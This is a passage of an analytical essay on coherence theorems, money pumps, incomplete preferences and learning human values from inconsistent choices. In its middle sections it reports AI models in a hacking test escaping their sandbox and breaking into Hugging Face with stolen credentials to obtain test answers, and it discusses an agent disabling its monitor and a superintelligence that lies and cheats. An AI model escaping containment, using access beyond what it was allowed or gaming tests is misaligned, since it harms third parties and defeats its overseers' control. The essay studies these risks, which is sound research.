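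The theorem thus derives probabilities from the avoidance of dominated policies, which is a substantial result. But it assumes the utilities in the table, the 4s, 2s and 1s. Since each policy's result in each kind of weather has a utility, the agent can already compare any two results, and its comparisons are transitive. If the agent couldn't rank a result of P against a result of Q, we would have no numbers to put in the table.

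Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator has the same limit. If the administrator buys a $1,000,000 liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, he could have saved more people with the same budget. To avoid such mistakes, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, apart from complications with large, indivisible purchases. But he needs a consistent price only because he wants to save as many lives as possible, and that goal already gives him a complete ranking of the outcomes.

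Some readers objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the phrase for any theorem that links sensible behaviour to some consistent structure. Arbital's encyclopedia page *Coherence theorems* also uses it broadly, including both results about dominated strategies and results that map coherent beliefs or decisions onto mathematical structures. One critic compared Thornley's title to claiming that no impossibility theorems about voting exist because their assumptions don't always hold. The complaint about the title is reasonable, but a theorem that assumes completeness still can't show that agents without complete preferences will suffer losses.

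### The egg and the album

In an example from Thornley, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and she still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. She therefore has a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

Gustafsson discusses a two-step money pump that Ruth Chang originally suggested against such preferences. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A⁻ the egg with a dollar less. The agent owns A and knows in advance what swaps she can make. She can first keep A, in which case she gets no second offer, or swap it for B. If she takes B, she can then keep it or swap it for A⁻. She may accept the first swap because she doesn't prefer A to B, and the second because she doesn't prefer B to A⁻. She then has the egg and a dollar less than if she had done nothing.

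However, her preferences don't require her to accept both swaps. Thornley proposes that she follow a policy of never choosing an option if she has turned down one she strictly prefers to it. She turned down A when she gave up the egg, and she strictly prefers A to A⁻, so under this policy she keeps the album. She loses nothing by her own standards, because she didn't prefer A⁻ to the album.

One might worry that in a more complicated case the policy would make her act against her preferences. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because she prefers A to B, but she also prefers B to C. By transitivity, she prefers A to C as well. So both of the remaining options are worse than A, and if she had foreseen this, she would have kept A. Thornley's proof therefore needs three assumptions:

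- Her strict preferences are transitive.
- She knows in advance which trades are coming.
- She can use backward induction to predict her own later choices.

The policy can fail if she doesn't know what is coming. She might give up the egg expecting the album, but then the trader withdraws the album and offers her the egg with either one or two dollars less. The policy then forbids both options. Thornley answers that such a loss comes from her ignorance, not her preferences, since surprises can also hurt an agent with complete preferences.

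### Does it matter what she turned down?

Gustafsson also has a pump that is supposed to force a loss on anyone with a preferential gap. It adds a principle of precaution, which says that she should not risk ending up with a slightly worse version of what she could have now unless there is a chance of something she prefers. The agent owns the egg and faces up to four offers, each of which ends the dealing if she accepts:

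| Offer | What she gets if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, less $1 |
| 2 | The egg, less $2 |
| 3 | The album |
| 4 | The album, less $1 |

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. But she might accept or refuse offer 4, so refusing offer 3 risks leaving her with the album less $1 instead of the album, and it can't get her anything she prefers to the album. Precaution requires her to accept the album. At offer 2 she is effectively choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks costing her $2 instead of $1, so she pays the dollar.

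Thornley's policy also blocks this money pump. If she has turned down the album, she won't accept the album minus $1, and if she has turned down the egg minus $1, she won't accept the egg minus $2. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer.

The disagreement is about whether she should take account of the options she has given up. Gustafsson assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options the agent still has. So once the egg is gone, he sees nothing irrational in her picking A⁻ over the album. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to stick to their plans unless they prefer not to, but he denies that rationality requires this.

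He may be right about rationality, but the coherence argument is about what advanced AI agents will do. If neither choice at the second step is irrational, an agent can have a habit of choosing the one that avoids a loss, and its designers or training process might well give it that habit. To predict that its preferences will become complete, we would need a reason to think it won't have this habit.

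### Committees that refuse to trade

John Wentworth had already defended incomplete preferences in 2019. In *Why Subagents?*, he considers a system that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. No one can exploit this system, but its choices don't fit any utility function over toppings that ranks one above the other. Wentworth shows that a committee of utility maximisers can represent such preferences if every member must approve each trade. He was thinking partly of financial markets, which can be impossible to exploit even when they have no single utility function.

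For instance, if one member of a two-person committee values an orange at two apples and the other values it at four, the committee will buy oranges for two apples or less and sell them for four or more. It never loses fruit by trading back and forth, although it has no single exchange rate between apples and oranges. By contrast, Alice, a trader in Yudkowsky's essay, starts with eight apples and one orange. She gives eight apples for two oranges, then sells one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with one orange and only five apples.

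The committee instead misses opportunities. If a merchant offers to sell two oranges for five apples on Monday and to buy two oranges for seven apples on Tuesday, the committee would gain two apples by accepting both offers. But the first member vetoes Monday's trade because he values the two oranges at only four apples, and the second member vetoes Tuesday's because she values them at eight. Thornley makes the same point with options like the egg and the album. An agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers won't swap A for B, even if it could then swap B for an improved version of A.

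In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell take up this weakness and argue that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make agreements that complete those preferences. Suppose the committee knows that only one of the merchant's offers will arrive, and that each is equally likely. By his own valuation, the first member would lose the equivalent of one apple from buying the oranges and gain three from selling. The second would gain three from buying and lose one from selling. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each gains the equivalent of one apple on average. They will then trade with the merchant as if an orange were worth about three apples, as a single utility maximiser might.

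Thornley replies that the losses come from the veto rule, not from the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent with the same incomplete preferences could choose between whole plans. It would then accept both offers, because accepting both is better than refusing both, and it wouldn't need to change any preference. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this defence formally. His agents rule out any plan they like less than another available plan, then carry out one of the rest. His results hold for a series of choices of any size or complexity.

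An observer might still be unable to tell such an agent from one with complete preferences. The LessWrong commenter dxu asks for an example of an agent that avoids a money pump by planning this way and that we can't represent as having changed its preferences. Such an example is hard to find for a single plan. If the agent can also toss coins to choose between plans, the arithmetic of the complete class theorem applies to the committee, with its members taking the place of the possible states of the weather. Any plan that isn't dominated then maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, so a single utility function fits everything the agent does while it follows the plan.

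But we can find the weights only after the agent has picked its plan. Before that, its preferences leave several plans open, and two copies of the agent might pick different ones. Thornley adds that if the agent always keeps the egg in the two-step pump, we learn only that it doesn't strictly prefer the alternatives. We can't infer that it values the egg and the album equally, and it might respond differently if offered the album in another setting. A forecaster who assumed complete preferences would expect an extra dollar to decide the agent's choice, and would sometimes be wrong.

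Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) proves a result without assuming the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. In a simple world where every action has a definite result and only the final state matters, some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. For example, suppose an agent can get from any state to any other but always stays where it is. Staying is optimal only if the starting state is at least as good as every other state. For the policy to be optimal from every starting state, all the states must therefore have the same value.

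This gives the word "coherence" some content, because it rules out every utility function over final states that favours one state over another. But it doesn't show that the agent has lost anything. An agent with a preferential gap between every two states could also stay where it is and never end up with something it likes less than what it had.

### Pumps that use gambles

The independence axiom is the other main target of money pumps, because people violate it in choices like those Allais devised. In Yudkowsky's version, someone prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is equivalent to tossing a coin for the chance to make the first.

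Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump with a switch. The switch is set to the $1 million option, and a coin toss will decide whether the player gets to play. Before the toss, she pays a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. If she wins the toss, she pays another penny to set it back, because the $1 million is now certain. Like the three pizza swaps, this pump fails against a player with foresight, who knows she would switch back and so doesn't pay the first penny.

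Gustafsson again has a version in which she loses money. Suppose the switch starts on the $5 million gamble, and before the toss the player can pay a penny to glue it in place. If she doesn't, and she wins the toss, she can move the switch for free. She knows she would move it, leaving her with a 50% chance of $1 million overall. She prefers a 45% chance of $5 million, even with a penny less, so she pays for the glue. She could have had the same gamble for free by leaving the switch alone.

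*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that an agent can safely violate the axiom by committing to a plan. It draws on a result by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed that independence follows if an agent carries out its plans and bases each choice only on what is still possible. An agent that gives up the second condition can leave the switch alone without glue. The essay also says that foresight alone protects an agent from money pumps, but the player in the glue example has foresight and still pays.

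Commitment is more demanding here than with the egg and the album, because a player who wins the toss must turn down a sure million that she now prefers to the gamble. This never happens under Thornley's policy, which only settles choices in which neither option is preferred. One reply in the essay is that an agent may care about the whole sequence of gambles, in which case sticking to the plan isn't against its preferences. If so, the outcomes are no longer just sums of money.

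*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) extends the money-pump argument to agents whose choices depend on whether they know the odds. The small model Qwen3-4B may be such an agent, since it preferred known odds to unknown ones. Elga and Gustafsson argue that, under general conditions, such agents will give up for no gain what they could have kept for free. Their argument avoids one of the more doubtful assumptions in standard backward induction, that an agent expects to choose rationally even after it has chosen irrationally.

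### Which axioms have support

Thornley suspects that if the case for completeness fails, money pumps support none of the other axioms either. That goes too far. Gustafsson's arguments for the stronger axioms do assume completeness, but two of his most important results don't:

| Requirement | Does Gustafsson's argument assume completeness? |
|---|---|
| Strict preferences never form a cycle | No |
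| Adding the same chance of C to A and B never reverses a strict preference between them | No |
| Full transitivity | Yes |
| Adding the same chance of C to A and B always preserves a strict preference between them | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes |

An agent might prefer A to B but have a preferential gap between them once the same chance of C is added to both. That violates the stronger form of independence but not the weaker one, and only the stronger form is enough, with the other axioms, to yield expected utility.

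Continuity has the least support. Gustafsson calls his argument for it almost a money pump. Suppose someone will pay a dollar to remove any risk of sudden death, however small. A trader can then charge her a dollar to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk, or an even smaller one. But she gets a lower risk of death for her money each time, so she hasn't paid for something she could have had for free.

The arguments for the two requirements that don't need completeness also apply only to agents that foresee the offers, have stable preferences and consider only what they can still get. An agent that sticks to its plans against its current preferences can avoid both money pumps. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) also concludes that the simple argument from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails, but he thinks that how it fails can help us decide how to model advanced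 AI.

Finally, each money pump assumes a fixed set of outcomes. Thornley points out that an agent that pays to trade ice-cream flavours in a circle has a reason to change if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades. Gustafsson excludes such cases with a rule like Broome's. But an AI system might care about differences that no reasonable person would, so forecasters need evidence about what it values before using a money pump to predict its behaviour.

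A forecaster with that evidence can make limited predictions. Suppose a more capable agent had GPT-OSS-20B's cyclical preferences about whether to save the athlete, the executive or the old woman, and cared only about who survived. It could end up paying for a series of swaps that returned it to its original choice, so it would have a reason to revise its preferences. An agent that couldn't rank the three people would not have that reason, provided it kept track of the options it had turned down.

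## What would justify assuming that advanced AI agents are coherent?

Forecasts about advanced AI often assume that a capable agent will maximise the expected value of a single utility function. Money pumps don't establish this, but other evidence might. The assumption would be well supported if we had reason to believe four things:

- The utility function ranks a narrow enough set of outcomes that some behaviour would contradict it.
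- The agent cares about the outcomes in that set.
- Some process removes inconsistencies from the agent's preferences.
- The agent's values stay the same from one context to another.

Evidence for one of these premises may not support the others. For example, training might make an agent care about finishing whatever task it has without making it care about the same things in every task.

### Outcomes narrow enough to rule something out

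Any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, so a forecaster has to assume something narrower. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that the same is true of the familiar worry that an AI maximising a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, and its designer mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the mistake can cause nothing worse than a stubbed toe. The worry makes sense for functions that get some broad concept wrong, such as whether people care about their experiences reflecting reality.

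What we can predict about an agent depends on what we count as an outcome. Suppose an agent goes through one of two doors and then presses one of three buttons. Behind the left door, all three buttons leave the agent in the same state. Behind the right door, each button leads to a different state. If we assign utilities at random to the four possible final states, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4. If we instead assign them at random to whole histories, including the button presses, the probability is 1/2, because there are three histories behind each door. So we need to assume that the agent cares about where it ends up to predict that it will probably keep its options open. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has proved more general results about random rewards and the options they favour.

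*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses the narrow version, in which only the final state has value. But many sensible goals are about what happens along the way, so some people who defend coherence arguments expect capable AIs to maximise utility over trajectories instead. In their view, the arguments still work if an agent cares about several future moments or about a total over a long period, and fail only if its preferences about its immediate actions outweigh its preferences about what happens later.

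The view that an agent maximises a utility function over trajectories predicts little until we know how the agent values trajectories. Such an agent might lock its user up somewhere safe for 50 years if it wants her to be powerful at the end of them, but it would not if it wants her to make her own decisions throughout those years.

If we also assume that the utility of a trajectory is a sum of separate amounts for each year, we get a testable prediction that the agent's preference between two events next year doesn't depend on what happened last year. The author who wants readers every year for a thousand years doesn't fit this prediction, because once a year passes without a reader, she can't get what she wanted and has no reason to care whether she has readers the next year. A forecaster who assumes a sum therefore needs some reason to think that an AI won't have a goal like hers.

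### Does training make agents care about outcomes?

An agent might understand the world very well and still not care what happens in it. Shah imagines a system that can predict events and work out how to change them, but whose actions don't depend on those predictions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system. But this is a fact about the people who build AI, and we can't derive it from the axioms of expected utility theory.

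Yudkowsky argued in a comment under Shah's essay in the second half of 2026 that almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that lead an agent back to where it started. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories in which it trades apples for cherries, cherries for bananas and bananas for apples, but training would remove that preference. He thinks this is also why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

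Yudkowsky cites a recent incident. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an isolated environment in July 2026. The models exploited an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with packages to reach the internet. They inferred that the AI hosting platform Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test, and used stolen credentials and other flaws to break into its servers. He thinks that models with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this.

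A reply in the same thread divides the argument into two claims: that the agent cares about outcomes, and that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will be dangerous. Shah's point was that the second claim isn't enough without the first. Yudkowsky supports the first by predicting that developers will keep training AI systems on long tasks and grading the results. That prediction may well be correct, but it is a premise about training and doesn't follow from coherence.

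The two sides disagree less about the forecast than about how to argue for it. The person who wrote the reply also expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes by default, but thinks the lack of a proof means researchers may be able to prevent this. Another participant objects that people have long used "coherence arguments" to refer to arguments about training as well. Whatever we call the premise, justifying it requires knowing what training does.

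Training removes a preference only if acting on it lowers the agent's reward. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 when it finishes a task, and each step reduces the reward by 1%. Finishing in ten steps earns 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, while adding a three-step detour reduces this to 0.99¹³ ≈ 0.88, so training will tend to remove the detour. But if the reward doesn't shrink with time and the agent has steps to spare, the detour doesn't lower the reward and may survive. A habit of choosing option "A" when two options are equally good may survive for the same reason. If developers also grade how an agent reaches a result, training may create preferences about histories.

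The break-in is good evidence that models can choose many steps in succession because of where they lead. It is weaker evidence about what the models value in general. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests, and the models broke in to get the test's solutions. A model with one lasting goal might do this, but so might a model that adopts a new goal with each task.

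In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes predicts that artificial superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefits it, unless someone invents new techniques to prevent this. An imaginary optimist in his dialogue objects that people and language models provide plenty of evidence against this prediction. The objection is fair for systems that resemble today's, but language models first learn by imitating text, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about agents that developers train mainly by grading results. Shah has become more inclined to expect goal-directed AI, because he now thinks that reinforcement learning with large neural networks has a better chance of producing very capable systems. He adds that it isn't clear such training leads to goal-directed systems.

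### What would remove the inconsistencies?

Shah showed that an agent could be coherent whatever it does. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that forecasters need probabilities. If agents with inconsistent preferences tend to revise them, some kinds of behaviour will become more common, even if none becomes impossible. She describes three routes by which this could happen:

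- An agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences.
- Designers, or a process that selects for success, may have an incentive to make agents more coherent.
- Coherent agents may have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

Grace mainly discusses self-reform. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that doesn't let her attend the morning classes. A utility function over histories can fit these choices, as Shah would say. But if the program actually wants the user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. It therefore has a reason to change.

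This argument requires the program to have preferences that we can distinguish from its behaviour. Grace illustrates the distinction with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a rest, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second couple to drive off once they agree.

Richard Ngo, commenting under Grace's essay, objects that she doesn't explain what internal preferences are. If a utility function only describes behaviour, it can't explain how an agent thinks. Grace tentatively defines a preference as something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour. In the car, we know what the conflict is because we know about the two people. For an AI, we would need a comparable account of the parts that produce its choices. Linear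 probes can find information about a model's preferences, but they don't show which parts of the model are in conflict or whether anything would resolve the conflict.

If an incoherent agent does reform, Grace expects its new values to resemble its old ones. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated to the balls. It will also waste less, just as a company achieves more by keeping any one of three chief executives with different plans than by switching between them. Reform should therefore usually make an agent pursue its existing aims more effectively, and Grace concludes that this at least weakly increases the risk from AI.

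Her guess is plausible for agents with conflicts about how much to pay for things, but less clearly so for an agent with a preferential gap. Such an agent can avoid losses by keeping track of what it has turned down, so the pressure may lead it to adopt a better rule for making choices without changing its values.

#### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to change?

Grace mentions in a footnote that an incoherent creature may have no reason to reform by its own standards, a doubt she later developed. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They can swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, losing a dollar through two trades they didn't mind making. They can repeat this many times, so they are in effect indifferent between their current wealth and much less. Reversing the trades shows that they are also indifferent between their current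 wealth and much more. If every other good has a price in dollars, their indifference extends to those goods too.

So the loss isn't clearly bad by her own standards. She ended up with less money, but through trades that were acceptable to her. The diner who pays to swap pizzas in a circle has an even stronger defence, because she considered each swap an improvement. Grace asks why such a person should revise her preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements. Those same preferences could give her reason to become less coherent.

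The doubt is serious, but it relies on combining the person's judgements into chains. She may say she is indifferent at each step and still firmly prefer $10 to $9 when she compares them directly. An agent has a reason to avoid the loss if it gives priority to direct comparisons between the start and end of a plan, but not if it gives priority to the individual trades. We can't tell from the axioms which kind of agent we will get, so we need to know how the agent makes decisions. Grace notes that people seem to become more coherent over time, and wants an explanation of why that would also apply to an alien mind.

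#### Designers and competitors

The doubt doesn't affect the other two routes, since a designer can have a reason to change an agent that has no reason to change itself. But designers want agents that serve them, which isn't the same as wanting coherent agents. Grace imagines an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you will want to fix it, even though its preferences are consistent. A company may also be content with a model whose choices vary in ways its customers like or don't notice. And if developers train a model to match people's judgements, it may learn people's framing effects along with their values.

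Competition also removes only certain inconsistencies. In the thread under Shah's essay, one participant imagines a class of teenagers trading in a pretend stock market. The teenagers don't care about making pretend money and only want share prices to show numbers they find funny, so other traders could easily exploit them. Another participant replies that the teenagers would soon run out of money, after which most trades would come from players who behave coherently. That is true if losing money means losing influence over prices. But it doesn't show that the teenagers would change what they want, and it doesn't apply if the teacher gives everyone new money each morning.

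AI companies might or might not have a commercial reason to make their systems consistent. A trading system whose inconsistencies lose money will probably be replaced, but a chatbot can have inconsistent views about pandas and cockroaches for years without losing customers. Grace similarly expects competition to make agents consistent about resources that help them survive. Such an agent might value computing time consistently without having a stable ranking of moral outcomes.

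We can't tell from any of this how strong the pressure toward coherence is. AI Impacts concludes only that it is greater than zero for agents that are already somewhat goal-directed. People still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and Grace suggests that some incoherence, such as hypocrisy, may have benefited our ancestors. AI systems could change much faster, because developers can retrain them and some may be able to modify themselves. But Shah notes that a very capable agent might leave an inconsistency alone because fixing it isn't worth the effort.

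Studies disagree about whether larger models have more coherent preferences. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent on tasks where models reasoned or acted for longer. These studies mostly compare finished models. A more direct test would follow one model through training and check whether its inconsistencies disappear, and whether those that hurt its performance disappear first.

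### Values that depend on the context

An agent with consistent preferences in each situation may still have different preferences in different situations. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), the LessWrong writer DragonGod argues that we should expect this. A system is strongly coherent in DragonGod's sense if it always picks the action with the highest expected value according to one fixed utility function over states. People and other animals instead have what the essay calls values, which are context-dependent influences on their decisions.

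The essay's main evidence comes from evolution. Fear, play, friendship and love helped our ancestors survive and have children, but people value these things for their own sake. Selection for a single objective therefore produced creatures with many separate values. DragonGod expects the same of deep learning, and thinks that a capable system will mostly repeat the kinds of thinking that worked during its training. DragonGod calls all of this low-confidence speculation, and asks for experiments on whether systems become more coherent with longer training or larger size.

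Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) explains how training could have this result. Suppose a developer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led the robot to the bin, such as recognising a crisp packet and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button controls its reward, but it won't necessarily want to press it. The rewards have strengthened thoughts about rubbish, and those thoughts may not lead the robot to plan how to get at the button.

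Given the example, we can't infer that an agent maximises reward just because training selected it for high reward. An agent could still learn to do so, since a robot that pressed the button by chance during training would be rewarded for it and might well press it again. The more defensible claim is that an agent need not try to maximise its reward, and that its values depend on what it was doing when it was rewarded. Yudkowsky's argument about circular trades is consistent with this, because the robot can lose any habit that stops it from reaching the bin without acquiring a goal that covers everything else it does.

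On this view, an agent can still use a utility function as a tool. Turner, whom DragonGod quotes, calls utility "a measuring stick which is pragmatically useful in certain situations". Someone who loves both dogs and diamonds may compare them on a common scale when she draws up a budget, so that she doesn't waste money that could have bought more of either, but that doesn't give her one utility function that she applies everywhere. A reader commenting on the essay similarly argues that agents may resolve the conflicts they notice between things they currently care about, but needn't become utility maximisers in every respect, because doing so could go against their existing preferences.

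DragonGod asks critics whether they would take a pill that turned them into maximisers of a simple utility function. Most people would presumably refuse. Other critics answer that an agent can refuse the pill and still build a separate machine that maximises expected utility. For example, a programmer could put a capable model inside a loop that generates plans, scores them with a fixed function and carries out the best one. DragonGod doubts that we know how to design competent maximisers this way, because we train capable systems rather than specify how they work.

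The critics have shown that a strongly coherent AI is possible, which is enough to make it worth preparing for, but not that training usually produces one. Their loop would also need a stable scoring function. If the scores came from a language model whose exchange rates change when it writes a video script instead of a news article, the system would pick different plans depending on how someone described them.

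Another commenter distinguishes two meanings of coherence, which are having a narrow goal and not acting in one context in ways that undermine what one does in another. A model that only predicts text is coherent in the second sense but not the first. Reinforcement learning on a sparse reward may give a model a narrower goal but make its behaviour in different contexts conflict more. So if a model becomes more single-minded within each task, we can't conclude that its values have become more stable between tasks.

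### Using coherence as an idealisation

A researcher can assume that agents maximise expected utility without believing that real agents do. One reviewer of Shah's essay defends studying perfectly goal-directed agents as a simpler special case, and compares starting with messier agents to trying to understand molecules without atoms. Shah accepts a similar role for expected utility theory, which an agent can use to choose under risk if it already has probabilities and a complete ranking of outcomes.

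Economists have long used the assumption this way, and their predictions can be right even if the assumption is false, as Gary Becker pointed out in 1962. Suppose shoppers with $30 each divide their money between apples and bread at random. They buy 15 apples on average when apples cost $1, and 7.5 when apples cost $2. An economist who assumed that they maximise utility would probably have predicted that sales would fall. That prediction would have been right even though the shoppers don't maximise utility, because it also follows from their limited budgets.

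To justify treating agents as coherent, a researcher should show that her conclusion changes little when the agents are somewhat noisy, have preferential gaps or respond to wording. She could simulate such agents, or measure how far real ones depart from coherence in the setting she is studying. An average consistency index of 0.88 might be good enough for estimating how a tax will affect spending. She doesn't need to claim that anything inside the agents resembles a utility function.

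Someone who claims that advanced AI agents will in fact maximise one utility function has to specify the outcomes that function ranks, show that the agents' choices depend on those outcomes and not on how they are described, and give evidence that a function fitted in some contexts predicts choices in others. A forecast about systems that don't exist yet also requires a reason to think that developers will still use the training that produced these results.

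The standard should be even higher when a forecast concerns a single rare decision, such as whether an agent will disable the software that monitors it. Errors by thousands of shoppers may cancel out, but there is nothing to average when the outcome depends on one choice. An idealised model can show that an agent maximising a particular utility function would disable the monitor. To estimate how likely a real agent is to do this, we need to know whether it has that utility function and whether it would still act on it in a situation its training never included.

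## Learning what people want when no single utility function fits them

Developers who want an AI system to serve people need to turn people's choices into an objective that a training algorithm can optimize. The usual method fits a single utility function to those choices, although no such function matches them exactly.

### From votes to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

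The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices. If answers x and y have scores r_x and r_y, the probability that a rater picks x is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_y − r_x)).

If x scores one point more than y, raters should pick x about 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices, so if raters pick x 73% of the time, the reward model should learn a gap of about one point.

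This random utility model makes strong predictions. If x beats y 73% of the time and y beats z 73% of the time, each utility gap is one point, so the gap between x and z is two points and x must beat z 88% of the time. A group of raters may not fit this pattern, even if each rater is perfectly consistent.

### Three raters who produce a cycle

Suppose three raters rank a brief answer, a thorough one and a funny one:

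| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brief | Thorough | Funny |
| Ben | Thorough | Funny | Brief |
| Cleo | Funny | Brief | Thorough |

The brief answer beats the thorough one, the thorough one beats the funny one, and the funny one beats the brief one, each by two votes to one. These majorities form a cycle, so no assignment of scores to the answers can match all three. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives the answers equal scores and predicts an even split of votes on every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would think the raters were indifferent, although each has firm preferences.

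In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if there are no ties, a score can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. They also prove that if at least three raters rank the answers at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This holds even if some answers are more popular than others, within limits.

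That result is less alarming than it sounds because it concerns only whether there is a cycle anywhere among a large number of answers. A score can get one cycle wrong and still predict nearly every vote. Real raters also agree about a lot, such as whether an answer is gibberish. With only three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings produce a cycle.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) measured how well a single set of scores, one per model, fits 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the votes' log-odds unexplained, while sampling noise alone would leave about 2.5% (p = 0.008). So no single set of scores generated these votes, but the best set lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit in a coin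 toss. The evidence against a single set of scores was also weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The scores rank whole models, averaged over many prompts, so cycles among individual answers could be more common.

A score can also go wrong when there is no cycle at all. Suppose answer A is correct but technical, B is readable and partly right, and C is readable and plainly wrong. Raters can easily see that B is better than C, but they struggle to check A:

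| Comparison | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|
| A over B | 60% |
| A over C | 60% |
| B over C | 88% |

Most raters prefer the better answer in every pair, and A is the best answer. But when raters compare each pair equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their overall share of wins, which is 60% for A and 64% for B. The reward model therefore ranks B first, and developers would train the language model to write answers like B. Xing uses these log-odds to illustrate what happens when raters find some differences harder to notice than others.

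A 50–50 split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way raters can't see. More votes of the same kind wouldn't show which is true. Xing proves that we can't use choices alone to distinguish an answer's value from the attention raters paid to it or from their habits, such as preferring a familiar format.

### The same behaviour with opposite values

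Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result about individuals. They model a person as a reward function, which represents her values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

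In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with opposite values. She may want money and have worked out that Bob probably has the weaker hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think his confidence means he holds the winning cards.

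We could learn more by watching Alice play with Bob's cards face up. If she calls only when she has the better hand, she seems to want money. But her behaviour also fits an Alice who wants to lose and always picks the action that serves her aims worst. Both would act the same way in every situation, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.

A scientist would normally prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function, and show that this doesn't solve the problem. Running any planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Three absurd explanations are almost as short as that:

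- Alice values nothing, and her planner just lists what she does.
- Alice plans perfectly, and all she values is doing exactly what she does.
- Alice plans as badly as possible, and all she values is not doing what she does.

A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it also has to specify which of Alice's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of their values would have to specify the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, but the reversed explanation doesn't depend on it. Whatever the right planner and values are, we can flip the sign of both by adding a few characters to the program, without changing the behaviour.

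They conclude that a system must start with some assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### Assumptions about how people err

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a system can learn what people want using a few such assumptions. They describe a student who allows two weeks to write a paper, works through the night and still misses the deadline because she underestimated how long the work would take. A system that instead assumed she gave too much weight to short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing at night and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

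The researchers simulated people with various biases walking through mazes that contained rewards. A neural network then tried to infer the rewards from their routes. In some versions it also learned how the people planned, on the assumption that they planned in the same way in every maze. The researchers scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred values:

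| Assumption about the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Plans well, with random errors | 79.7% |
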